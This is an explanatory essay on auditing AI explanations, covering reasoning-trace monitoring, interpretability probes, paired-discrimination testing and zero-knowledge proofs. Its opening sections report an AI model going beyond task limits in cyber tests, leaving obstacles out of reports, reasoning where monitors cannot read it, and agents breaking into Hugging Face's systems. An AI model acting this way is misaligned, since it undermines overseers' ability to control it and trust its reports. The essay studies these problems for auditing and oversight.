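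OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks." In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra cannot yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. Both statements fit the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning.

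But a more capable model can do more without writing out its reasoning. According to Financial Express, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning, only calls to tools. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of a network repeatedly before producing the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra's traces than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, their models could do most of their reasoning in a form nobody can read.

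OpenAI reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If the flagging relied partly on the model's reasoning traces, some of the drop could reflect less revealing traces rather than better behaviour. OpenAI later made a similar point in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), emphasising that its measure of how often the model reasons about being graded or monitored counts only reasoning that appears in the trace.

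Traces are still useful to people who can read them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cyber exercises and found that it often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. Nobody could have learned that from its actions alone. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. He wrote that the work would have been much harder without traces.

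OpenAI monitors full traces itself and admitted outside investigators after a serious incident, but an ordinary client such as the lender receives only the answer and perhaps a summary. The answer can also omit things. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

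### Testing a stated reason against the model's internals

OpenAI concludes from its results that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the trace. One possibility is to look inside the model while it runs. At each step, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called representations, that stand for something, such as a city, a digit or the fact that a letter-writer has retired.

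A simple way to find a pattern for retirement in the model's activations is to train a small classifier, called a probe. The tester collects activations from letters that mention retirement and letters that don't, then trains the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new letters, the activations contain information about retirement, but the model may not use it in its decision. To find out, the tester can suppress the pattern while the model reads the applicant's letter. If the recommendation changes from refusal to approval, retirement mattered, whatever reason the model gave. This test can mislead if suppressing the pattern also disturbs something else.

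Circuit tracing is more ambitious because it tries to follow the steps between input and output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from components that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they worked out which components were active and how strongly each influenced the others, and drew the result as a graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by changing the matching patterns in the original model and seeing whether the output changed as predicted.

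One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59. The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the answer at around 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they led to 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

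That explanation describes a valid method and reaches the right answer, but it isn't how the model did the sum. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe doing it, and it learned to add separately during training. Similarly, a model trained on many refusal letters could explain a loan refusal with "your repayment plan is vague" because such letters often give reasons like that, whether or not that was why it refused the loan.

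In this example the model answered at once and explained itself afterwards. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach the answer. The same paper shows that a tester can sometimes tell whether written steps produced an answer. The researchers asked Haiku for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and told it that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the answer of 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the 4 from the user's message by 5 to find the cosine it needed. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did calculate the root it reported. The two written solutions look equally sound, so a reader would need the internal evidence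 to tell them apart.

Other work suggests that models have limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another test, he put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the word's pattern into the model's activations before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model's reply therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, but its explanation was false.

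In July 2026, Gurnee and others studied verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. In the addition example, Haiku's answer depended on a rough estimate that didn't appear in its explanation. If a model can't describe the relevant state, asking it for a more honest or more detailed explanation may not help a client.

### How much these methods cover, and who can use them

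Circuit tracing has so far worked mostly on short prompts and simple questions. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse. An applicant's letter may run to several hundred words, and the reasoning trace that follows to thousands. Probes take much less effort to run, but the tester has to decide in advance what to look for, so a probe for retirement won't reveal that the applicant's spelling counted against them.

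A result about one letter also can't establish a claim about a property of the model. Suppressing the retirement pattern might leave one recommendation unchanged even though the model counts retirement against other applicants.

All of these methods need the model's weights or activations, which a hosted service doesn't provide. The lender could hire someone to run them on an open-weight model, whose weights are public, but the findings would apply to the downloaded copy. On a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it admits can run them. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations instead of relying on traces. If OpenAI does this, the lender will have to learn the results from OpenAI.

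## Whether a client can catch a false explanation

A client that can't look inside a model can still compare the provider's explanations with the decisions the service returns. In the loan example, the provider tells the lender that the model refused the applicant because she had no savings, when the real reason was her age. Whether anyone catches this depends on how many decisions they see and whether they can choose which decisions those are.

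### The bouncer problem

*Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares the provider of a hosted model to a bouncer at a nightclub. Because it is illegal to turn people away for their skin colour, a bouncer who does so will give another reason, such as their shoes. One of the paper's real examples is Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button. An earlier study had found that the button's explanations were incomplete and could mislead.

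They divide a model's inputs into permitted features, which the provider is willing to mention, and forbidden features, which it is not. A feature may be forbidden because the law bars its use, or because the provider wants to protect a business secret or avoid bad press. A rule is innocent if changing the forbidden features never changes its decision. In the loan example, age is forbidden, and income and savings are permitted.

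They also assume a strict kind of explanation. "No savings" explains a refusal only if the model refuses everyone without savings. Explanations that met this standard would reveal discrimination, because a forbidden reason can't affect the decision when a permitted one always leads to a refusal. But someone who receives a single explanation can check only that it fits her (she really has no savings) and that it fits the decision (it is a reason for refusing, not approving). She can't check whether the model also refused everyone else without savings.

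The provider can exploit this gap because some innocent rule always agrees with the decision. Income and savings divide applicants into four kinds, and an innocent rule approves or refuses each kind, so there are 2^4 = 16 innocent rules. Each rule has an opposite that reverses all four decisions, and exactly one rule in each pair refuses an applicant with a high income and no savings. Eight of the 16 rules therefore agree with the refusal. The same argument works for any number of features, so half of all innocent rules agree with any single decision.

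Some of the eight rules would sound absurd, such as the one that approves only people with a low income. But the provider needs only one that sounds sensible, such as "approve anyone who has a high income and savings". It can then cite that rule as the reason for the refusal, and the applicant cannot tell that it actually used a different one.

Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately give the provider little freedom. It has to explain every decision, and it can't misstate the applicant's details or give a reason that contradicts the outcome. Real explanations are usually less constrained, which makes deception easier. However, the impossibility result covers only one explanation at a time, and a client who sees several decisions has more evidence for spotting a false one. The headline of Kayser-Bril's (2019) interview with the two researchers for AlgorithmWatch, *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for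 online services*, claims proof of something much broader than this result.

### Pairs that no innocent rule allows

Suppose the lender submits another applicant who has a high income and no savings but is under 60. If the model approves him, a lack of savings can't have been enough for the earlier refusal. Similarly, someone turned away from the nightclub for wearing white shoes might see another person admitted in white shoes.

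The bouncer could reply that the real problem was white shoes without a tie. The two people must match on every permitted feature to rule out such replies. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two inputs with the same permitted features and different decisions. The two loan applicants are an incoherent pair, since both have a high income and no savings. No rule that uses only permitted features could approve one and refuse the other, so the provider can't explain the difference by giving another permitted reason.

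Incoherent pairs exist exactly when a rule's decisions depend on a forbidden feature, such as age. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), the preprint of the same work, proves the two directions separately. If a rule ignores age, two applicants who differ only in age always get the same decision, so there are no incoherent pairs. Conversely, if there are no incoherent pairs, changing an applicant's age to 40 never changes the decision. A new rule that treats everyone as if they were 40 therefore makes the same decisions as the original. Since the new rule uses only permitted features, the original rule ignores age too.

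The credit model allows four comparisons between someone under 60 and someone over 60 with the same income and savings. Only the two comparisons between high-income applicants are incoherent, so a lender that picks one of the four at random has an even chance of finding the problem.

An incoherent pair proves that the model uses a forbidden feature, but it proves deception only if the provider has denied using that feature. A provider that openly used age would produce the same pairs. A pair also does not make every other explanation false. If the model refuses a low-income man over 60, the explanation "because his income is low" is still true, even though age decides the outcome for other people.

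The test also requires the client to know every permitted feature. If the model uses how long someone has lived at an address and the lender doesn't know this, two applicants who look identical to the lender may differ in a way that explains the different decisions. This is a serious obstacle for services with many inputs, and the earlier study of Facebook's advertising found up to 893 features. Random variation in a service's answers can also look like discrimination, so the lender should repeat both queries before accusing the provider. Finally, the test can't detect permitted features that stand in for prohibited ones. If postcode is permitted, a model that uses it in place of race produces no incoherent pairs.

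### How many pairs a client would need

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how common incoherent pairs are in the German Credit data, using a version with 24 features for each of 1,000 bank customers. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and status (which the data combine), age, and being a foreigner. They trained 30 small neural networks, about 77% accurate on average, to label customers as good or bad risks. For each network they set aside 50 customers, replaced each customer's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the label changed.

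When they swapped all four features at once, the label changed in 4.25% of pairs on average. If p is the share of incoherent pairs, a client that tests n independent pairs misses them all with probability (1 − p)^n. To reduce that probability to 1%, the client needs

n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p).

With p at 4.25%, this gives about 106 pairs, but the preprint gives 160. The journal version repeats the preprint's figures without deriving them. All five published figures fit a confidence level of 99.9% instead of the stated 99%, provided that the figures for employment and age have changed places:

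| Features swapped | Incoherent pairs | Published number for 99% | Formula at 99% | Formula at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 245 | 368 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,703 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 106 | 159 |

The error makes the test look harder than it is, but the differences between networks have a larger effect. For all four features, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points, so a network one standard deviation below the average has only 1.12% incoherent pairs, and the client would need about 409 tests. The client also doesn't know in advance what share of pairs is incoherent. If it tests 160 pairs and finds no incoherent ones, it can be 99% confident that fewer than 3% of such pairs are incoherent. But a network with incoherent pairs as rare as those for sex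 and status would pass that test about 65% of the time.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that detection is impractical for an isolated user. That is true of the applicant, who submits one application and gets one decision, but much less true of the lender. At one cent a request and 60 requests a minute, testing 160 pairs would cost $3.20 and take about five minutes, and testing 2,555 pairs would cost $51 and take under an hour and a half. As Le Merrer and Trédan point out, the provider could limit or block a client that sends many near-identical applications, so the lender should secure the right to test in its contract.

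They also tried artificial applicants, made by setting one forbidden feature to a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100. This produced incoherent pairs 8.09% of the time, compared with an average of 1.45% for swapping single features between real customers. Artificial applicants are therefore a more efficient way to find incoherent pairs, but the provider may recognise them, or argue that it doesn't matter how the model treats people who don't exist.

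Strong discrimination is easier to find than weak discrimination. Let b be the approval rate of the favoured group, and let α be the other group's approval rate divided by b, when both groups have the same permitted features. If the model never approves a disfavoured applicant while refusing the favoured counterpart, the share of incoherent pairs is

b × (1 − α).

In the credit model, half of applicants under 60 get approval and nobody over 60 does, so b is 1/2, α is 0 and half of all pairs are incoherent. A less extreme case is α = 0.8, a threshold the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has advocated for spotting discriminatory outcomes. With a 50% approval rate, 10% of pairs would then be incoherent and the lender would need 44 tests for 99% confidence. With a 10% approval rate, the share drops to 2% and the lender would need about 228.

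Paired tests and comparisons of approval rates can each detect bias that the other misses. A model might favour older applicants who have savings and younger ones who don't, yet approve both age groups equally often. Paired tests would show that age affects its decisions, even though the approval rates look fair. If a model uses postcode in place of race, changing only race in paired tests would reveal nothing, but approval rates could differ sharply between racial groups.

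### What applicants can learn by pooling explanations

Applicants can't usually run paired tests, but they can compare the letters they receive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study whether a group of users, or an organisation acting for them, can check explanations this way. The group has a random sample of people, with a decision and explanation for each, but can't submit its own inputs.

They treat an explanation as a region and a simple rule, and define the local loss as the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. For the explanation "no savings", the region is everyone without savings and the rule is "refuse". If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the credit model approves one of the four kinds without savings, so the local loss is 1/4. A group that pooled 40 cases would expect to find about 20 people without savings, five of whom were approved.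 Those approvals would show the group that the explanation was false, without any access to the model.

This works because the region is large. The locality of a set of explanations, written λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region that any of them uses. In a sample of n people, about n × λ fall inside that region, so the group needs around 1/λ people to expect one who does. If an explanation applied to one person in 100,000, the group would have only about ten people to check it against in a sample of a million.

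A group can't reliably get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, with far fewer than 1/λ cases, no method of analysing the data can always estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is above some limit. For any method, and almost any population with a continuously varying feature, they construct a model and a set of explanations that make the estimate wrong at least a third of the time. In their construction, a group that sees only a few people from a region learns nothing about whether the region's explanation is good.

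They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. However, the guarantee requires many cases. If the group sets the limit at 10% and wants to measure it to within a tenth of its value, the main term in the number of cases is 10,000/λ, before constants. If each explanation covers a tenth of the population, the group would need about 100,000 cases, although far fewer would reveal a crude falsehood like the one about savings.

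To show how small regions can become, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine a population spread over three concentric spheres. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. The explanation for a person on the outer sphere uses a ball-shaped region and a flat boundary between the two decisions. Because a flat boundary can't follow the curve of the spheres, either the boundary gives the wrong decision for at least a sixth of the people in the region, or the region contains at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features.

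With five features, that limit is one person in 81. With ten, it is one in 19,683. With 20, it is 3^−19, or less than one in a billion, so a group would have to pool over a billion cases on average to find one other person in the region.

The spheres are an artificial example, and the paper doesn't measure how small a region explanations cover in practice. It argues informally that a saliency map for one photograph gives almost no information about other photographs. The general lower bound also covers a different kind of explanation from the one in the sphere example, namely box-shaped regions where the rule always gives the same decision. But the figure of a billion doesn't depend on the general bound, because nobody can check a rule about a region without finding people in it.

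Pooling works best when explanations use few features and cover large regions, and anchors for tabular data are the most promising case. In Ribeiro and colleagues' test on loan records, anchors covered 17% to 29% of cases on average. If 100 of those borrowers pooled their explanations, a typical anchor would apply to about 20 borrowers.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) extends the result for explanations of this kind. It bounds how many cases it takes to learn the share of approvals in each person's region, which a group needs to know to check an anchor. The bound depends on how complicated the model might be and on how many people one can find who all lie outside one another's regions and whose regions contain both approvals and refusals. A few tiny regions barely affect the average accuracy because few people are in them, but many small, separate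 regions make the task very hard, which supports the earlier negative result. The task can be hard even for someone who knows the model exactly, because the share of approvals in a region also depends on how common each kind of person is.

Le Merrer and Trédan also considered pooling as a way to find incoherent pairs. A group that waits for every possible kind of applicant to turn up needs a number of cases roughly equal to the number of kinds times its natural logarithm. That is about 17 cases for the eight kinds in the loan example, but about 280 million for 24 yes/no features. Members would also have to show one another private details such as their savings and employment.

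*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines whether better algorithms could solve such problems. It presents the conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple. If that is right, explanations are most dependable for simple models, where they are least needed because the provider could publish the rule itself, as Rudin recommends.

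### True explanations that leave something out

Comparing explanations with decisions can expose a false explanation, but a provider may instead choose which true explanation to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob's model rejects. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned up to €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had stated a preference for explanations that change as few features as possible, so he should have given her the explanation about her sex.

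Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's own ranking puts another one above it. They tested whether an auditor could detect this on a public income dataset, with ten candidate counterfactuals per person. The provider avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code and its stated ranking. When the stated ranking was by distance from the original person, the auditor could detect cherry-picking from the first ten cases. When it was by the number of features changed, the auditor could detect none in the first ten cases, because the explanations the provider sent scored as well as the best ones available. The auditor could detect it in eight of the first 100 cases.

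A provider has even more control if it looks at all the candidates first and then announces a reasonable ranking that puts its favourite on top. Randomness in the search also makes this kind of selection harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues generated counterfactuals with and without the sensitive features, using many random seeds. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the version that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted version, so an auditor can't assume that selective explanations will look worse. Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible under almost all realistic conditions for recipients who have only the explanations to compare.

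But if Alice or someone acting for her can query the model with only her gender changed, a single approval shows that the decision depended on her gender. She doesn't need to prove that Bob cherry-picked.

### How truthful explanations shorten an audit

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an easier case for the auditor, in which the provider keeps the model secret but answers every query with a true decision and a true explanation. The auditor wants to know whether changing one feature, such as gender, ever changes the model's prediction. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. This takes a number of pairs proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of pairs that get different predictions.

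For a linear model, one truthful counterfactual is enough. A linear model adds up its inputs with fixed weights and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold. Suppose it approves when

3a + 4b ≥ 25

and ignores a third feature, c. For an applicant with a = 0 and b = 0, the nearest approved point is a = 3, b = 4, with c unchanged. The shortest route to a flat boundary always meets it at a right angle, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. The auditor can see that a and b matter and that c does not.

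This proves that the model ignores c for every applicant, which paired tests could do only by covering every possible input. But the auditor must know that the model is linear, that the provider has returned the nearest point by straight-line distance, and that the features can change by any amount. With yes/no features, the nearest counterfactual may leave an important feature unchanged, as it does when the credit model refuses a low-income applicant under 60.

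For decision trees, the explanation is the series of tests that led to the prediction. The auditor checks whether the feature appears in it and, if not, alters the input to explore another branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the size of the tree. In practice it was much smaller. The following results are averages over 1,000 runs:

| Data and feature | Tree depth | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
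|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, gender | 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit defaults, sex | 15 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 2 | 9 |

Anchors were less reliable. A true anchor adds nothing if it covers only inputs whose decisions the auditor could already have worked out. More typical anchors helped. On the income data, they let the auditor learn a linear model to the same accuracy with less than half as many queries.

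### Whether direct tests make explanations redundant

These savings depend on the provider telling the truth. Yadav and colleagues find that when a provider returns correct decisions with false explanations, checking an anchor can take more work than ignoring it. To estimate an anchor's precision to within a margin Δ, the auditor needs a number of queries proportional to 1/Δ². For a margin of five percentage points and 99% confidence, their formula gives 1,060 queries. If 5% of pairs respond to a change in the feature, random paired testing would find such a pair with 99% confidence in 90 pairs, or 180 queries. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who expects false explanations should ignore the anchors and test the decisions.

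The case for direct testing has become stronger since then. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) estimates differences in how well language models perform for different groups, using only their outputs. The method selects queries in batches and updates the estimate after each batch. One test used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, to guess people's professions from a collection of about 50,000 biographies. A client could run such an audit on a model whose provider offers no explanations.

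Providers may object that so much testing would let a client copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) addresses this with queries that compare groups instead of revealing individual decisions. In its experiments, these queries gave useful estimates of fairness while revealing much less about the model than ordinary queries. But a client who sees only the comparison can't check the decisions behind it.

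Explanations still have some uses that direct tests do not replace, such as showing the client where to look. A lender that suspects age discrimination can test for it, but a model with 100 features may depend on one that nobody suspected. To search each feature for a 1% share of incoherent pairs, the lender could take 459 applicants and change each applicant's features one at a time. These roughly 46,000 queries would cost $464 at the prices above and take 13 hours. A large lender could afford this, but a truthful explanation could point to the right feature at once. A lender also has little reason to doubt an explanation that goes against the provider's interest, such as one that lists age as a factor.

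Explanations can also make specific claims that the client can test. If the provider claims that the applicant would have got the loan with savings, the lender can resubmit the application with savings added. If the credit model still refuses it, that one query shows the claim is false. The lender learns much less from being told that savings were "a factor". It should therefore ask for counterfactuals, even though it can't easily confirm that a counterfactual is the nearest one. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling inputs closer to the applicant and checking whether any also changes the decision, but they accept that this won't always work.

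Another approach is to score explanations for signs of manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreates a known attack in which a discriminatory model is built so that LIME or SHAP makes the discriminatory feature look unimportant. The paper's own measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanations better than the manipulated ones. This is promising, but it shows only that AXE can rank explanations against each other. A client that has only the provider's explanation would need another one to compare it with.

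If a lender can query a model, direct tests are a better way than explanations to check whether it uses a particular feature, and explanations are best treated as leads. An applicant usually can't test anything, and the explanation may be all she has. If so, how far she can rely on it depends entirely on the testing that someone else has done.

The auditor, rather than the provider, must choose the test cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) warns that a provider can fool an auditor by publishing a biased sample of its decisions as evidence of fairness. Even well-chosen tests can fail, because the provider also supplies the answers. Yadav and colleagues say an auditor cannot detect a substitution if every decision and explanation it sees comes from a model other than the one in use. Kayser-Bril recalls that Volkswagen similarly programmed cars to behave differently during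 pollution tests. Le Merrer and Trédan told Kayser-Bril that the problem is like restaurant hygiene, which inspectors check in the kitchen because looking at the dishes is not enough.

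## Proving that an explanation was computed as stated

A provider can take a decision from one model and the explanation from another, as it could have done when it said the applicant was refused for lack of savings. Cryptography can prevent this without revealing the model to the lender. The provider first commits to one set of weights, then sends a proof with each decision that both the decision and the explanation came from those weights.

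### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short string that the provider computes from its weights and publishes. It is binding, because the provider can't later find different weights that match the same string, and hiding, because no one can learn anything about the weights from the string. To keep the weights hidden, the provider mixes a secret random number into the calculation. The credit model's three yes/no inputs allow only 2^8 = 256 rules, so without that number the lender could compute the string for every rule and see which one matched.

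A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it did a calculation correctly on the committed weights, without revealing them. Suppose the credit model gives one point for a high income, one for being under 60 and none for savings, and approves anyone with two points. The weights 1, 1 and 0 are secret. For the refused applicant, the provider proves the statement "I know weights that match the published commitment, and they give this application fewer than two points." The lender already has the commitment and the application, so only the weights are hidden from it.

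Such a proof system is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest provider can always convince the client of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of convincing the client of a false one. Zero-knowledge means that the client learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

To build a proof, software rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, called an arithmetic circuit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that the provider encodes all the steps in a polynomial, which the client's software checks at a few points instead of repeating the steps. A few points are enough because two different polynomials agree at only a tiny share of the possible points, so a false one almost certainly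 fails the check. For operations that are not additions or multiplications, such as exponentials, the provider uses a precomputed table of inputs and outputs and proves that each pair it used appears in the table.

### How ExpProof proves a LIME explanation

Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof to prove that a LIME explanation was computed as stated. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. The provider starts by publishing commitments, just once, to its weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture, such as its number of layers, has to be public. The provider can publish its LIME settings or only commit to them. A lender should prefer published settings, since a commitment would show only that the settings never change.

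Everyone also needs to see the same commitment. If the provider gave one commitment to the lender and another to an auditor, each could receive valid proofs about a different model. The lender and the auditor can rule this out by comparing the commitments they received.

For each application, the lender sends the applicant's details and a random number of its own. The provider returns a decision, an explanation and a single proof that covers the following:

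1. The weights and the provider's random number match the commitments.
2. The decision is the model's output for this application.
3. The altered copies come from the agreed random process.
4. The model's outputs for the copies are correct.
5. The linear model fits those outputs, and the explanation lists its largest coefficients.

The third item is there because a provider that controlled the random process could run LIME a thousand times and keep the most flattering result. ExpProof adds the provider's random number to the lender's to make a key. A hash function, which scrambles its input into output that looks random, then turns the key into the altered copies. The provider commits to its number before seeing the lender's, so it can't control the sum. The lender can't either, because it doesn't know the provider's number. The protection would fail if the lender used software supplied by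 the provider that chose the lender's number in a way the provider could predict.

The fifth item would be expensive to prove by solving the whole fitting problem again inside the circuit. ExpProof checks the finished solution instead. It fits the linear model with lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients so that many of them become zero. Leaving out the distance weights, let X hold the n altered copies, y the model's outputs for them, w the coefficients and α the strength of the penalty. Lasso minimises

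l(w) = (1/2n) × ‖Xw − y‖² + α × ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' sizes. A second function, called the dual, is

g(v) = −(n/2) × ‖v‖² − vᵀy.

If every entry of Xᵀv lies between −α and α, g(v) is at most the minimum of l. The provider supplies both w and v, and the minimum must then lie between g(v) and l(w). If the duality gap, l(w) − g(v), is at most some small ε, then l(w) is within ε of the minimum.

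The simplest case has one copy and one feature, with X = 1, y = 1 and α = 0.2. A coefficient of 0.8 gives l = 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18, and v = −0.2 gives g = −0.02 + 0.2 = 0.18. The gap is zero, so 0.8 is the best coefficient. If the provider claims 0.5 instead, l is 0.225, and no permitted v raises g above 0.18. The gap is then at least 0.045, far more than the 0.001 that ExpProof allowed in its experiments.

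With this tolerance, the provider could report any coefficient from 0.76 to 0.84 in this example and still pass. The range is wider when the altered copies lie close together, because changing a coefficient then has little effect on the fit. Yadav and colleagues say ε should depend on how much error the user can tolerate, which is a reason for the lender to set it.

### What the proofs cost and how faithful the explanations are

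The experiments used small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 16 units each, and small random forests, with five or six trees. The three datasets covered incomes (14 features), credit card defaults (23) and the German Credit borrowers (20). Each explanation used 300 altered copies and listed five features. On a server with 64 processors, a proof for a neural network with standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was no larger than 13 KB. For random forests, the maximums were about two minutes, 0.14 seconds and 16 KB. At the maximum times for neural networks, a provider would need about two and a half hours to prove 100 explanations, and the lender could check them all in 12 seconds.

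Proof systems work with whole numbers, so Yadav and colleagues rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point. The provider has to make its decisions with the rounded model, or the proof will describe a slightly different model from the one in use.

Yadav and colleagues compared four versions of LIME, which drew altered copies of the input either evenly from a box or from a bell curve centred on the input, with or without distance weights. They measured fidelity by counting how often the explanation and the model made the same prediction on 1,000 points near the input. The versions scored about the same, with overlapping error bars, although the bell curve did slightly better on the credit card data. They favour the bell curve without distance weights, which was faithful and took fairly little computation to prove.

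This measure can overrate an explanation. If the model refuses nearly everyone similar to an applicant, an explanation that always predicts refusal will score well without identifying any reason. BorderLIME, another of the versions tested, addresses this by stepping away from the input in several random directions until the decision changes. It then runs LIME at the nearest point it found where the decision changes. Its explanations were at least as faithful as those of standard LIME and sometimes more so, but a proof took 4.85 minutes on average instead of 1.17. The step size is one more setting to agree on, since steps that are too long can miss a nearby change in the decision.

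Larger models cost more, mainly because the provider has to prove the model's output for every altered copy. These are the proving times in seconds for networks with 16 units in each layer:

| Hidden layers | Drawing the copies | Checking the lasso fit | Proving the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.5 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 60.3 | 108.2 |
| 20 | 24.5 | 60.7 | 179.0 |
| 40 | 25.6 | 62.3 | 319.5 |

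The times for two layers add up to more than the 1.5-minute maximum for a whole proof, so the table shows proportions more reliably than totals.

Language models are far beyond this range. Yadav and colleagues cite 15 minutes as the best time for proving one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. An explanation that uses 300 altered copies needs 301 outputs, which would take about 75 hours at that rate. Memory is also a problem. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that a proof from ezkl, the software library ExpProof uses, exceeded 14 MB for a model 512 units wide, and that ezkl could not handle wider models on a machine with 64 GB of memory. ExpProof's widest network had 64 units. *NanoZK* proves parts of each layer separately, at under 4 KB per part, but it proves only a language model's outputs, not explanations of them.

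*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) described ezkl as the most mature open-source library of its kind but not yet suitable for production. The paper also listed the need to reveal the model's architecture as a notable limitation. That may matter little for a standard credit model, but a company that treats its model's design as a trade secret would object to revealing it.

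A provider can reduce the computation needed by proving only some of the results. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system, IMMACULATE, that proves a random sample of a model's outputs and binds the provider to the rest. If a similar system checked a random 5% of explanations, chosen after the provider had sent them, a provider that faked 100 would escape detection with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. This would protect a lender with many customers, but a single applicant's explanation would have only a 5% chance of being checked.

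No equivalent of ExpProof seems to have appeared for the Shapley values of input features. These would be easier to prove than LIME in one way, because they involve no fitting problem. But calculating them exactly is infeasible for a model with many features, so the provider would have to prove an estimate from randomly chosen orderings and use a shared key to choose them. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley values that measure how much each training example is worth, rather than each input feature. It reduces the computation by sorting the examples into buckets and proving facts about the bucket counts, instead of handling each test-training pair separately.

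### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the provider extends ExpProof to Shapley values and commits to a reference group made up only of people over 60. Age, income and savings then all receive values of zero for the refused applicant, as before. The proof is valid because the provider used the committed weights, the right formula and the agreed reference data, but the lender still doesn't know why the model refused her.

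ExpProof could also prove an empty LIME explanation, one whose coefficients are all zero because the model refuses every altered copy. A commitment can still enforce a contract that fixes the method in advance, because it stops the provider from choosing a convenient reference group or neighbourhood after seeing the applicant.

A correct run of LIME can still give a wrong explanation, such as the one that suggested approval for a low-income applicant under 60. The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for Shapley values also apply even when the values come with a proof that they were computed as stated.

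A commitment also does not make the model fair, since a provider can commit to a model that refuses everyone over 60. Yadav and colleagues warn that a provider could train a model to give innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions, by rewarding such explanations during training. A commitment would not prevent this, because it would only bind the provider to using that model.

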